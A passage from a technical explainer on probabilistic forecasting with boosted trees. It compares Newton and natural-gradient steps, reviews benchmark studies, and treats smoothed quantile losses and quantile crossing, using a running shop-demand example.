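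Setting every Hessian to 1 avoids dividing by a tiny number, so the step becomes −2.98/3 = −0.99. März and Kneib tried this while looking for a faster way to train a more flexible model with many parameters, and found that it generally lowered accuracy. Setting the Hessians to 1 also turns Newton boosting into ordinary gradient boosting, which has a different problem.

### Measuring a step by how much it changes the forecast

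An ordinary gradient step depends on how the modeller writes the parameter. For the three days near the mean, the average gradient is 0.993 if the trees learn log s, 0.050 if they learn s, and 0.0012 if they learn the variance s². All three versions describe the same normal family, but one step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives different forecasts.

| Parameter the trees learn | Standard deviation after an ordinary step | Standard deviation after a natural step |
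|---|---|---|
| log s | 18.11 | 19.03 |
| s | 19.995 | 19.01 |
| s² | 20.000 | 18.98 |

Duan, Avati and colleagues (2020), who developed NGBoost, trace the problem to how the gradient measures distance. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest for a small step of fixed length, measured in the units of the parameters. Steps of the same length can change the forecast by very different amounts. Moving the mean by two units barely alters a forecast with a standard deviation of 20, but if the standard deviation is 0.5, the old and new forecasts barely overlap.

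A better measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the extra log score that a forecaster expects to pay for issuing a new distribution when outcomes come from the old one. If the mean changes by δ and η by ε, the divergence between the two normal distributions is

ε + (s² + δ²) / (2s² exp(2ε)) − ½.

For small changes, exp(−2ε) is approximately 1 − 2ε + 2ε², and the expression reduces to

½ (δ²/s² + 2ε²).

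The coefficients 1/s² and 2 form the Fisher information matrix, diag(1/s², 2). Averaging the products of the gradients over outcomes drawn from the forecast gives the same matrix. The square of −r/s² averages to 1/s², the square of 1 − r²/s² averages to 2, and the product of the two gradients averages to zero because positive and negative errors cancel.

The natural gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest for a fixed small divergence. To find it, multiply the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information:

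- for the mean, s² × (−r/s²) = −r;
- for η, ½(1 − r²/s²).

The three days near the mean have natural gradients for η of 0.495, 0.5 and 0.495, so the step is about −0.5. The observed Hessian, 2r²/s², is close to zero when outcomes happen to fall near the mean. The natural gradient instead uses the Fisher information, which is 2, the Hessian's average value if the forecast were right.

The natural gradient also has weaknesses. The next table compares steps for η, before the learning rate is applied, in leaves where all days have the same forecast.

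| Average r²/s² | Best change | Newton | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0067 | −2.5 | −74.5 | −0.99 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 | −0.69 | −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.69 | +0.38 | +3 | +1.5 |
| 25 | +1.6 | +0.48 | +24 | +12 |

Newton steps overshoot when the forecast is too wide, and both kinds of gradient step overshoot when it is too narrow. This overshoot is fairly harmless for the natural gradient, because a full step of (a − 1)/2 changes the leaf's average log score by −½(1 − a·exp(1 − a)). This change is negative, and so an improvement, for every a except 1, where the forecast already has the right spread. A full ordinary gradient step can worsen the score, and at a = 4 it raises it by 1.0.

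The invariance in the earlier table is also only approximate. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that it holds exactly only for infinitesimal steps. The three natural steps in the table agree closely because they are small. With a learning rate of 1, they would give standard deviations of 12.2, 10.1 and 1.6.

### How NGBoost works

In NGBoost, the user chooses a kind of tree or other simple model, a family of distributions, and a proper scoring rule. Training with the normal family and the log score goes as follows.

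1. The algorithm finds the single mean and standard deviation that give the lowest total score, and starts every row from them.
2. In each round, it computes the natural gradients for μ and η for every row at that row's current forecast.
3. It fits one regression tree to the gradients for μ and another to those for η. Each leaf predicts the average gradient of its rows.
4. It chooses one scaling factor for the whole round by a line search. The factor starts at 1, and the algorithm halves it until the scaled update gives a lower total score than the previous round.
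5. It subtracts the tree outputs from the parameters, after multiplying them by the scaling factor and by a learning rate, typically 0.1 or 0.01.

In the example leaf, a full step reduces the standard deviation from 20 to 12.2 and the average log score from 3.92 to 3.43, so the line search does not shrink the step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the standard deviation falls to 19.0.

The relative size of the gradients matters so much because NGBoost's line search chooses one factor for all leaves and all parameters, whereas Friedman's algorithm can search for the best constant in each leaf. If a leaf proposed the Newton step of −74.5, the search would have to halve the factor five times, to 1/32, to keep that leaf from raising the loss, and every other leaf would then take only 1/32 of its proper step. Natural gradients are on a comparable scale across rows and parameters, so a single factor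 suits them better.

Duan and colleagues show the effect with a small simulated dataset. Under ordinary gradients, rows that lay near the starting mean dominated the training. The model quickly narrowed its forecasts for those rows, while the means of the other rows hardly moved. The shop's model would show the same pattern on a holiday with demand of 130. The ordinary gradient is −0.075 for the mean and −1.25 for η, so a full step raises the mean by less than a tenth of a unit and multiplies the standard deviation by 3.5, as if the extra demand were noise. The natural gradient for the mean is −30, so a full step corrects the whole error.

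NGBoost can also train on the CRPS. It then replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the divergence that the CRPS implies, and the Fisher information with 2∫ ∇F(z) ∇F(z)ᵀ dz, where ∇F is the gradient of the cumulative distribution function with respect to the parameters.

The natural gradient has a drawback for the mean. It is just the error with its sign reversed, so the trees average errors without weighting them by 1/s². In the earlier leaf with one predictable and one unpredictable day, NGBoost would lower the prediction by 10, as squared error does, whereas Newton boosting raised it by 7.6. A library built on Hessians can keep the weights and still avoid the collapse if it uses the expected Hessian, 2 per day, for η. The step for the three days near the mean is then −2.98/6, again about −0.5.

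### The 2020 ablation and the 2022 benchmark

To test whether the natural gradient matters, Duan and colleagues removed it from NGBoost and changed nothing else. They used ten public datasets from the UCI repository, a standard collection for comparing methods. They held out a random 10% of rows from each for testing, chose the number of rounds on a validation set drawn from the rest, and retrained on the full 90%. They repeated this 20 times on most datasets. All models used the normal family, the log score and trees of depth three. Results on four of the datasets show the range (lower is better).

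| Dataset | Rows | NGBoost | Second-order steps | Ordinary gradients | Constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1,030 | 3.04 | 4.21 | 3.94 | 3.22 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | −0.49 | 0.10 | −0.52 | −0.37 |
| Power | 9,568 | 2.79 | 4.11 | 3.79 | 2.66 |
| Yacht | 308 | 0.20 | 4.11 | 3.29 | 2.02 |

NGBoost had the best average score on eight of the ten datasets, and the second-order version had the worst on nine. On seven datasets, boosting with ordinary gradients scored worse when the spread varied with the inputs than when it was held constant.

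This is strong evidence about NGBoost, but weaker evidence against Hessians in general. Strength in the Concrete data has a standard deviation of about 16.7 megapascals, so a single normal distribution for every sample would score about 4.2. The second-order version scored 4.21, so it had learned almost nothing. That version also differs from XGBoost and LightGBM. It replaced natural gradients with "saddle-free" Newton steps, a variant for losses that are not convex, and kept the single line search. XGBoost and LightGBM add up Hessians over a leaf before dividing, and can apply a leaf penalty.

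Two years later, März and Kneib trained a normal-distribution model of that kind with LightGBM on six UCI datasets, using Hessians and no natural gradient. It had the best average CRPS rank of the six models they compared, 2.5 against 4.2 for NGBoost. On the Concrete data, its median CRPS was 1.62 and NGBoost's was 2.52.

Regularisation probably explains part of this success. The LightGBM model had a leaf penalty of 1, and März and Kneib divided all outcomes by 100 to stabilise the derivatives. As in the last section, rescaling stops the penalty from suppressing the mean. If the outcomes in the shop example were also divided by 100, the penalty would shrink a three-day step for the mean by only about 1%, but would still cut the step for η from −74.5 to −2.9.

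Starting values are a less convincing explanation, because März and Kneib started their models from the constants that fit the outcomes best, and NGBoost does the same. Good constants do help Newton boosting. If the standard deviation started at 1 when it should be 20, η would need at least 60 rounds to reach the right value at a learning rate of 0.1. In a simulation, März and Kneib's XGBoost model stopped after 25 of a possible 500 rounds, which they attributed to the starting constants. But their LightGBM model started from the same constants and ran for nearly 500 rounds.

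The settings differed too much for the ranking to show the effect of the natural gradient alone. NGBoost used a learning rate of 0.01 and trees of depth three, with at most eight leaves. The LightGBM model used a learning rate of 0.1 and up to 16 leaves. Both ran for 1,000 rounds without tuning or early stopping, and März and Kneib warn that a thorough search over settings might change the ranking. *TreeFlow* (2022) cites RoNGBa, a variant that improved on NGBoost mainly through better settings.

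The comparison also depends on the score, because the CRPS barely penalizes a collapsed standard deviation. For the three days near the mean, the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.012 has an average CRPS of 1.3, better than the original forecast's 4.7, although its average log score is far worse, at nearly 10,000. Hessian-based training can therefore rank well on the CRPS even if its forecasts for some rows are far too narrow. A fair test would give both methods the same trees, tuning and penalties, and report both scores.

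### Updates that diverge and updates that stall

Schulte and Rügamer (2025), in *Additive Model Boosting*, explain why no single step size is safe for the spread. For boosted models made of linear terms and smooth curves, they prove that the normal log score is convex in the coefficients for the mean when those for the log standard deviation are fixed, and vice versa, but not in both together. For a leaf in which all days share one forecast, the two-parameter Hessian shows that the loss curves upwards in every direction only if the leaf's average outcome differs from the forecast mean by less than the standard deviation of the leaf's outcomes. The leaf with demands of 90, 110 and 130 meets this condition when the forecast mean is 100 but not when it is 90.

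Schulte and Rügamer also show that the curvature for the spread has no upper limit, because 2r²/s² grows without bound as s approaches zero. The usual convergence proofs need such a limit to determine how large a step can be. They ran gamboostLSS on two datasets whose spread changes with the inputs, one on household spending and one on CD4 immune-cell counts. With the larger learning rates, the loss for the variance model diverged within a few rounds. They advise using a small step and checking that the coefficients have settled and are not oscillating. Models with only one parameter can also need small steps. In a simulation with the Poisson family, boosting failed to converge at half of the learning rates between 0.02 and 0.07.

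These results are a reason for caution about joint training, but they don't establish how often boosted trees diverge in practice. The experiments used gradient steps without Hessians, and Schulte and Rügamer note that few convergence results exist for boosting with trees.

Gradients can also be too small. *Stagewise Boosting Distributional Regression* tracks the second parameter of a negative binomial distribution after the mean has reached its best value. Ordinary gradient boosting slowed within a few rounds and had not reached the right value after 1,000 rounds, because the loss was nearly flat there. It converged quickly for the standard deviation of a normal distribution. Small gradients are a bigger problem with non-cyclical updates, because a parameter that has them may never be updated, and the nearly flat loss curve makes the training look finished.

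The proposed remedy uses the sign of the gradient and largely ignores its size. Each coefficient moves by 0.001 to 0.01, and the algorithm drops the lower limit for the last 20% of rounds so that the model can settle. In each round, it also tries updating every combination of parameters (seven for a three-parameter family) and keeps the one that most improves the likelihood. In the three-day leaf near the mean, a cap of 0.01 would let the standard deviation fall only from 20 to 19.8 in one round. This would prevent a collapse, but the standard deviation would need about 250 rounds to reach 1.6.

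On survey data about undernutrition among young children in India, this method converged after about 1,300 rounds, while gamboostLSS and a variant with adaptive steps had not converged after 5,000. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, three parameters and 2,000 irrelevant inputs for each, the method combined with a filter on weak correlations found all ten true effects and three false ones. Gradient boosting with a step that discards unimportant inputs found three true effects and 50 false ones. Umlauf (2026), in *Paper in Stat*, summarises the published version and reports well-calibrated forecasts of hourly lightning counts in Austria from 9.1 million observations, 2.65% of which had any lightning. These models use linear terms, and the simulations did not include natural gradients. The results show that unequal gradients can hide important inputs, but not that the same remedy would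 improve boosted trees.

For trees, the closest advance is a Newton method with an adaptive penalty. *Gradient Regularized Newton Boosting Trees with Global Convergence* (Zozoulenko, Falkowski and colleagues, 2026) sets the leaf penalty in each round in proportion to the square root of the overall size of the gradients, so the penalty is strong early in training and fades as the model improves. The paper's code also multiplies the penalty by the number of rows in the leaf, so it still works in large leaves, where a fixed penalty has little effect. With a penalty of 1 per row, the step for η would be −0.98 for both the three-day leaf and the 300-day leaf.

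They prove that the gap to the lowest possible loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/k² after k rounds, for any learning rate up to 1. They also tested a loss that, like the log score for an overly wide forecast, is nearly straight in places. For a single prediction with an error of 2, a full Newton step on this loss changes the error to −8, and the next step changes it to 512. On wine-quality data, plain Newton boosting diverged at a learning rate of 1, while the new method reduced the loss faster than any other they tried. At a learning rate of 0.1, plain Newton boosting converged and was the fastest.

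The proof covers several outputs at once if the loss is convex, as it is for classification into many categories. It does not cover a mean and a log standard deviation, because their joint loss is not convex and its curvature can change without limit. The loss would be convex if the trees instead learned the normal distribution's "natural" parameters, μ/s² and −1/(2s²). Duan and colleagues point out that Newton and natural-gradient steps are the same when the trees learn a family's natural parameters. They chose the mean and log standard deviation anyway, so that one set of trees describes the size of the outcome and the other its uncertainty.

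## Fitting each quantile directly with boosted trees

Newton boosting on the log score goes wrong when the Hessian is close to zero. The pinball loss has a Hessian of zero almost everywhere, so a library that fits quantiles must replace the Hessian or smooth the loss to give it curvature. Fitting each quantile level with its own trees also lets the forecasts cross, so the predicted 90% quantile can fall below the predicted median.

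### The gradient of the pinball loss

For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ, the derivative of the pinball loss with respect to q is

−τ if y > q, and 1 − τ if y < q.

At the 95% level, each day with demand above the forecast contributes −0.95 to the gradient sum G, and each day below it contributes +0.05. A day one unit above the forecast contributes the same amount as a day fifty units above it. Because the gradient is constant on each side of the forecast, the second derivative is zero there, and it is undefined at y = q, where the gradient jumps. With H equal to zero, the leaf formula −G/(H + λ) has only the penalty λ in its denominator.

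The simplest substitute is a Hessian of 1 for every row. Without a penalty, the leaf value is then τ − p, where p is the share of days in the leaf with demand at or below the forecast. Take ten days with demands of 70, 80, 88, 94, 98, 102, 106, 112, 120 and 130, and a current 95% forecast of 110. Seven of the ten days are below 110, so the leaf value is 0.95 − 0.70 = +0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model would need about 2,600 rounds to reach 130, the forecast with the lowest pinball loss for these days, because the steps shrink further as the forecast passes 112 and 120. Dividing all demands by 20 would cut this to about 130 rounds, since the leaf value is a difference between two probabilities and does not depend on the units of demand.

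Friedman's older form of boosting avoids the problem because it gives each leaf the constant that most reduces the actual loss. For the pinball loss, that constant is the τ-quantile of the leaf's residuals. Parr and Howard's tutorial on gradient boosting describes the same procedure for absolute error, which is twice the pinball loss at the 50% level. Each tree is fitted to the signs of the errors, but each leaf predicts the median residual. In the ten-day leaf, the 95% quantile of the residuals is +20, so one round raises the forecast from 110 to 112. With fewer than 20 days in a leaf, the 95% quantile is the largest residual, so extreme levels need large leaves.

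A tree can find useful splits from the signs of the errors. In the earlier promotion example, ordinary days had a standard deviation of 15 and promotion days 30, both around a mean of 100. If the 95% forecast is 133 for every day, 98.6% of ordinary days and 86.4% of promotion days fall below it. The gradient sums for the two groups have opposite signs, so a split on the promotion flag has a positive gain. For the median forecast of 100, both shares are 50%, so the gain is zero.

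### What the libraries do

XGBoost has had a quantile objective since version 2.0. The user supplies one level or an ascending list, and by default the library grows a separate tree for each level in every round, according to XGBoost's parameter documentation. *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (Yao and Franklin, 2026) describes this objective as using the gradient above and a Hessian equal to the row's weight, which is normally 1. XGBoost used to follow this with a line search for the leaf values, but since version 3.4.0, released on August 4, 2026, it has used a smooth approximation instead, according to XGBoost's *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)*.

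LightGBM uses the older method, which chooses splits with a constant Hessian and then resets each leaf's value to a quantile of the residuals in that leaf. Each model fits only one quantile level. CatBoost, another widely used boosting library, has a multi-quantile loss that takes a list of levels, and each leaf of a shared tree stores one value per level.

XGBoost can now share trees across quantiles too. XGBoost *3.2.0 (2026 Feb 09)* added support for the quantile loss to its vector-leaf trees, whose leaves hold one value per output. Version 3.4.0 completed the feature for the histogram method of finding splits, though it is still officially experimental.

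In 2022 it was fair to object that the quantile loss does not suit Newton boosting because it has no curvature. One way around this is to use a constant Hessian and reset the leaf values, which gives up second-order information. Another is to smooth the loss so that it has some curvature.

### Smoothed versions of the pinball loss

Write u = y − q for the error. The Huber version replaces the kink at zero with a piece of a parabola of half-width δ:

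L(u) = w·u²/(2δ) if |u| ≤ δ, and w·(|u| − δ/2) otherwise,

where w is τ for positive errors and 1 − τ for negative ones. Its Hessian is w/δ inside the band and zero outside. Sluijterman, Kreuwel and colleagues (2024), in *Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss*, report that it therefore needs a large leaf penalty to converge, which turns training into gradient descent with a very low learning rate.

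Convolution smoothing, which Yao and Franklin bring into XGBoost from linear quantile regression, replaces the loss at u with a weighted average of the pinball loss ρ at nearby errors:

L(u) = ∫ ρ(v) K((v − u)/h)/h dv.

The weights come from a kernel K, a probability density, and the bandwidth h sets how widely they spread. With a normal kernel, the gradient with respect to q is Φ(−u/h) − τ and the Hessian is φ(u/h)/h, where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The gradient now rises gradually instead of jumping, and the loss stays convex for any bandwidth.

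Sluijterman and colleagues instead wanted a Hessian that fades slowly. Their arctan loss is

L(u) = (τ − ½ + arctan(u/s)/π)·u + s/π,

with Hessian 2/(πs) · (1 + (u/s)²)⁻². This Hessian integrates to 1 and has the shape of a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of s. The arctan loss is therefore a convolution loss too, with a heavy-tailed kernel.

The next table gives the Hessian for one row of data at the 95% level, with a smoothing parameter of 0.1 and outcomes that have a standard deviation of 1. The logistic loss is an earlier smoothing that Sluijterman and colleagues compare with their own.

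| Outcome's distance above the forecast | Huber | Normal kernel | Logistic | Arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.000015 | 0.066 | 0.0094 |
| 1 | 0 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00045 | 0.00062 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.00000002 | 0.00004 |

The arctan loss has a larger Hessian than the other smoothed losses only far from the forecast, and even there it is tiny. If every day in a leaf were two standard deviations above the forecast, the unpenalised Newton step would be about 24,000 standard deviations. The step is this large because Newton's method fits a parabola to a nearly straight line, which is also why the standard deviation collapsed in the last section.

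Sluijterman and colleagues therefore recommend standardising the outcomes, setting s between 0.05 and 0.1, capping each leaf value at 0.5 and using a learning rate of 0.05. A single round can then move a forecast by at most 0.025 standard deviations. They also set the minimum summed Hessian to zero, because with a smoothed loss a positive minimum would rule out leaves whose outcomes are far from the forecast, however many rows they contain. With a constant Hessian, it would only set a minimum number of rows per leaf.

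### How much smoothing shifts the quantile

A smoothed loss no longer has its minimum at the true quantile. For the convolution losses, the size of the error follows from the gradient. The expected value of Φ((q − Y)/h) is the probability that Y plus independent normal noise with standard deviation h is at most q, so setting it equal to τ gives the τ-quantile of Y plus that noise. If tomorrow's demand has a standard deviation of 20 and h = 20, the model would learn the quantiles of a distribution with a standard deviation of 28.3.

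The Huber version is biased the other way. As δ grows, it turns into an asymmetric squared error, which is minimized by an expectile, a kind of asymmetric mean. The 95% expectile of tomorrow's demand is about 123, while the true 95% quantile is 133. The table shows what each loss would give with perfect training.

| Loss | 95% quantile, smoothing of 10 units | Coverage of the 90% interval | 95% quantile, smoothing of 20 units | Coverage of the 90% interval |
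|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | 129 | 85% | 126 | 81% |
| Arctan | 136 | 93% | 143 | 97% |
| Normal kernel | 137 | 93% | 147 | 98% |

The bias depends on the smoothing width relative to the spread on a given day, but forecasters usually set one width for all days from the overall spread of outcomes. With a normal kernel and h = 10, the interval is 12% too wide on an average day and more than twice as wide as it should be on a predictable day with a standard deviation of 5.

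### Why separately fitted quantiles cross

No distribution has a median above its 90% quantile, but two separate models can easily predict one. Consider ten past days.

| | Promotion | No promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend | 130, 130 | 100 |
| Weekday | 90, 90, 160 | 90, 90, 90, 90 |

Suppose each model makes one split and predicts the value with the lowest pinball loss in each leaf. For the median, splitting on weekends leaves a total loss of 50 and splitting on promotions leaves 60, so the model splits on weekends and predicts 130 for a weekend day. For the 90% quantile, the losses are 45 for weekends and 24 for promotions, so that model splits on promotions and predicts 100 for a day without one. On a weekend day without a promotion, the predicted 90% quantile is therefore 100, below the predicted median of 130.

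Each model used the split that gave the lower loss at its own quantile level, but the two splits were chosen independently. Crossing is especially likely between levels that are close together, because their true quantiles differ little and a small difference between the two sets of trees can reverse the order of the predictions. XGBoost's official example, *Prediction Intervals with Quantile and Expectile Regression*, warns that crossing can happen.

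### Sorting and penalties

The easiest remedy is to sort the predicted quantiles for each row. For the weekend day, this gives a median of 100 and a 90% quantile of 130. Victor Chernozhukov, Iván Fernández-Val and Alfred Galichon worked out the theory of this rearrangement in a 2010 paper.

Sorting cannot make the summed pinball loss worse. The pinball loss equals τ(y − q) + max(q − y, 0), and the second term does not depend on τ. If the forecasts at levels τ₁ < τ₂ cross by a gap d, swapping them therefore lowers the sum of the two losses by (τ₂ − τ₁)d, whatever the outcome. In the example, the sum falls by 0.4 × 30 = 12.

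Chang (2025), in *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, objects to relying on sorting to fix crossed quantiles. The sorted values no longer minimise the loss of the models that produced them, and if most rows need sorting, it amounts to rebuilding the forecast. Chang instead fits all levels together and penalises each crossing. When a lower quantile exceeds a higher one by g, the penalty is μg + ½κg², and the algorithm raises μ and κ until almost no crossings remain.

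Sorting was more accurate than the penalty in Chang's simulation, which had 20 repetitions with 3,000 observations and 100 quantile levels. The typical error against the true quantiles was 1.12 for separate models with sorting and 3.56 for the penalised fit. Chang considers the difference negligible because school test scores, the intended application, have a measurement error of 10 to 15 points. The simulation used linear models, so it provides little evidence about how a penalty would work in boosted trees.

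Another approach makes crossing impossible by having the trees learn the smallest quantile and then the gaps between neighbouring ones. XGBoost does this for expectiles but not for quantiles.

### Trees shared by all levels

In the ten-day example, one tree for both levels would choose its split by the sum of the two losses, which is 95 for the weekend split and 84 for the promotion split. It would split on promotions and predict a median of 90 and a 90% quantile of 100 for days without one, and 130 and 160 for days with one. The forecasts cannot cross, because both quantiles in a leaf come from the same days. *Efficient Distributional Regression Trees Learning Algorithms for Calibrated Non-Parametric Probabilistic Forecasts* (Duchemin and Obozinski, 2026) uses this property for single trees and for forests, which keep the order because they average many trees.

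Boosting weakens the guarantee because each tree adds a correction to earlier forecasts. If all the days in a leaf share the same current forecasts, moving the forecast for each level part of the way towards the leaf's quantile at that level keeps the forecasts in order. After a few rounds, though, a leaf contains days with different forecasts, and corrections that suit most of them can push one quantile forecast past another on the remaining days.

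Newton steps are a second cause of quantile crossing. Sluijterman and colleagues illustrate this with a leaf that holds one observation. Demand is 100, the forecasts are 98 for the 85% quantile and 102 for the 95% quantile, and the arctan loss has s = 2. The gradient is large for the forecast that is too low and close to zero for the other, so a full Newton step moves them to 107.5 and 102.5, which puts the 85% forecast above the 95% forecast. With a learning rate of 0.05 they move only to 98.5 and 102.0, but repeated steps can still make them cross.

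As with trees shared by several parameters, trees shared across quantile levels work less well when the levels need different splits. XGBoost (2026) uses the term partition compatibility for the requirement that outputs benefit from similar splits on the inputs, and correlated outcomes are not enough to meet it. In its tests on ten datasets with many categories, shared trees had lower loss than separate trees on nine, though they often needed more rounds. In a simulation with irrelevant inputs added, shared trees also did less of their splitting on those inputs. Quantiles of one outcome probably share more structure than unrelated categories do, but the tests did not include quantiles.

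### Results with the arctan loss

Sluijterman and colleagues compared XGBoost's built-in objective, which at the time needed a separate model for each level, with shared trees trained on the arctan loss. They predicted ten quantile levels from 5% to 95% on six UCI datasets, and chose the number of trees, their depth and the penalties by cross-validation within each training set. The figures below are for s = 0.1. The crossing rate is the percentage of pairs of neighbouring quantiles that are in the wrong order.

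| Dataset | Pinball loss, arctan | Pinball loss, built-in | 90% interval coverage, arctan | 90% interval coverage, built-in | Crossing pairs, arctan | Crossing pairs, built-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.22 | 0.17 | 97.1% | 88.9% | 0.3% | 20.2% |
| Concrete | 1.4 | 1.5 | 86.1% | 81.3% | 3.2% | 16.1% |
| Kin8nm | 0.040 | 0.041 | 84.3% | 82.3% | 0.6% | 11.0% |
| Boston housing | 0.91 | 0.95 | 83.2% | 76.1% | 0.7% | 18.5% |
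| Yacht | 0.26 | 0.21 | 95.5% | 69.2% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| Wine | 0.17 | 0.17 | 88.7% | 61.2% | 2.2% | 5.3% |

Quantile crossing fell sharply on every dataset, while the pinball loss improved on three, tied on one and got worse on two, energy and yacht. The worse results are consistent with the bias calculation. In both datasets the inputs predict the outcome very closely, so a smoothing width of a tenth of the overall spread is large compared with the remaining uncertainty. On the yacht data, reducing s to 0.05 lowered the loss to 0.21, matching the built-in objective.

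The built-in model's coverage on wine was only 61.2%, despite an identical pinball loss. Sluijterman and colleagues traced the low coverage to 5% quantiles that were slightly but consistently too high. Wine ratings are whole numbers, which probably lowered coverage further, because a lower limit just above a common rating excludes every wine with that rating.

Sluijterman and colleagues also forecast the load on four substations of the Dutch electricity grid one day ahead, using three months of readings at 15-minute intervals and 81 inputs. The arctan model had lower pinball loss on two substations and higher on the other two, with differences of 0.01 or 0.02. At most 0.4% of its neighbouring quantile pairs crossed, compared with 2.1% to 12.8% for the built-in objective. Intervals from both models covered too few outcomes. On one substation nearly every quantile was too high, because the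 training data ran from October to early January and trees cannot extrapolate to the lower loads of the test period. They advise always recalibrating such intervals on held-out data.

Their experiment changed the loss and the tree structure together, so it cannot show which of the two removed the crossings.

### The August 2026 air-pollution study

Yao and Franklin separated the two changes by running every loss with both kinds of tree. Their real data were daily concentrations of fine particulate matter at 53 monitoring sites in northern California, with 21 inputs such as weather, land cover and the previous five days' readings. They tested on 2018, a year of severe wildfires. They trained each model on 52 sites, predicted the remaining one, and averaged the scores over all 53. They tuned the trees once, for squared error, and kept those settings for every loss. They standardised the outcomes,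 so a smoothing parameter of 0.5 means half the outcomes' overall standard deviation.

The results below are for nine quantile levels. A row counts as crossing if any two neighbouring quantiles are in the wrong order, which is a stricter measure than the arctan study used.

| Loss | Smoothing | CRPS, shared trees | Rows crossing, shared trees | CRPS, separate trees | Rows crossing, separate trees |
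|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | none | 1.18 | 22% | 1.33 | 36% |
| Arctan | 0.1 | 1.20 | 2% | 1.20 | 29% |
| Huber | 0.1 | 2.65 | 75% | 2.60 | 97% |
| Huber | 1.0 | 1.21 | 4% | 1.22 | 36% |
| Laplace kernel | 0.1 | 2.03 | 45% | 1.82 | 75% |
| Laplace kernel | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0% | 1.42 | 3% |
| Normal kernel | 0.1 | 2.53 | 57% | 2.32 | 84% |
| Normal kernel | 0.5 | 1.36 | 0% | 1.37 | 5% |

At a smoothing level of 0.5, the convolution losses removed quantile crossing, but their CRPS of 1.36 to 1.41 was 15% to 19% worse than the built-in loss's 1.18. Yao and Franklin credit the smoothed losses with lower CRPS as well as no crossing, but the convolution losses had lower CRPS only than the Huber and arctan losses at the same smoothing level. The arctan loss at 0.1 offered the best compromise, with nearly the same CRPS as the built-in loss and crossing in 2% of rows.

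The study computed the CRPS before sorting the quantiles. Sorting lowers the pinball loss on an evenly weighted grid, so it would probably have reduced the built-in loss's CRPS of 1.18 a little further and removed its crossings. On this evidence, a forecaster who is willing to sort has little reason to accept a smoother loss just to avoid crossing.

Sharing trees reduced crossing for every loss in the table, but its effect on accuracy is harder to judge because the shared and separate trees found splits differently. The shared trees used XGBoost's histogram method, while the separate trees used its exact method, which is discouraged for quantile regression in an older official XGBoost example. That may account for part of the improvement from 1.33 to 1.18. In Yao and Franklin's simulation of 50 sites with sudden pollution spikes, sharing made little difference with the built-in loss. CRPS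 was 2.72 with shared trees and 2.71 with separate ones, and crossing fell only from 13% to 12%. For the arctan loss at 0.1, crossing fell from 19% to 1%. The study describes the constant-Hessian version of the built-in objective, so its results may not carry over to XGBoost 3.4.

Smoothing did better on one practical task, estimating the chance that pollution exceeds the US daily standard of 35 micrograms per cubic metre. Yao and Franklin sorted the quantiles and interpolated between them to get a probability for each day. Pollution exceeded the standard 736 times. The probabilities added up to 747 exceedances with the normal kernel, 672 with the built-in loss and 977 with the arctan loss. A classifier trained directly on whether pollution exceeded the standard predicted 1,344.

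The 90% intervals from the shared trees show the biases calculated earlier. The Huber intervals covered only 74% of outcomes, while the convolution intervals covered 97% to 98%. The arctan intervals covered every outcome but were wider on average than the whole range of the data. The minimum of the arctan loss cannot explain such widths, since its bias at the 95% level is no larger than the normal kernel's when the smoothing is about as wide as the spread. They more likely result from how the model trained.

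The built-in loss gave 87% coverage and the best interval score, 20.6, against 25.6 for the Laplace kernel and 30.0 for the normal kernel. Yao and Franklin discount this result as partly due to undercoverage. But the interval score already penalizes misses, so the narrower intervals scored best even with that penalty.

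## Turning parameters or quantiles into intervals, probabilities and totals

The shop wants to know how much to stock, how likely it is to run out, and how much it will sell in a week. It can calculate the first two for a single day almost immediately from the parameters, or from the quantiles after some interpolation. For the weekly total, both methods also need a model of how demand on one day relates to demand on the next.

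### From parameters to quantiles

The forecaster gets the quantile at level τ by putting the predicted parameters into the family's inverse distribution function, F⁻¹(τ). For the normal family this is μ + z_τ·s, where z_τ is the standard normal quantile, 1.282 at the 90% level and 1.645 at the 95% level. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the 80% interval runs from 74.4 to 125.6 and the 90% interval from 67.1 to 132.9. One trained model supplies every level, including levels chosen after training.

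Quantiles computed from a fitted distribution function F cannot cross. If τ₁ < τ₂, every y with F(y) ≥ τ₂ also has F(y) ≥ τ₁, so the smallest y with F(y) ≥ τ₁ is never above the smallest y with F(y) ≥ τ₂. This holds for any distribution family, even if the trees predict its parameters badly.

It also defines quantiles for counts, where F rises in jumps. If demand for a product is Poisson with a mean of 2, F(4) = 0.947 and F(5) = 0.983, so the 95% quantile is 5. The 5% quantile is 0, because zero demand has a probability of 13.5%. The nominal 90% interval, from 0 to 5, therefore contains 98.3% of outcomes.

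Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, point out that even a perfect forecast of counts may unavoidably have such excess coverage, in which case a test for exactly 90% coverage would reject it given enough data. In their example, the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Four different 80% central intervals are valid, from [1, 2], which covers 80%, to [0, 3], which covers 100%. All four have the same expected interval score, 3, so the interval score still compares forecasts fairly when coverage is misleading.

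Mixtures, which are weighted sums of simpler distributions, usually have no formula for the inverse. Suppose a rival shop may close tomorrow, and the model gives a probability of 0.8 to a normal distribution with mean 92 and 0.2 to one with mean 132, both with a standard deviation of 12. The mixture has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, as in the running example. Its 95% quantile solves

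0.8 Φ((q − 92)/12) + 0.2 Φ((q − 132)/12) = 0.95,

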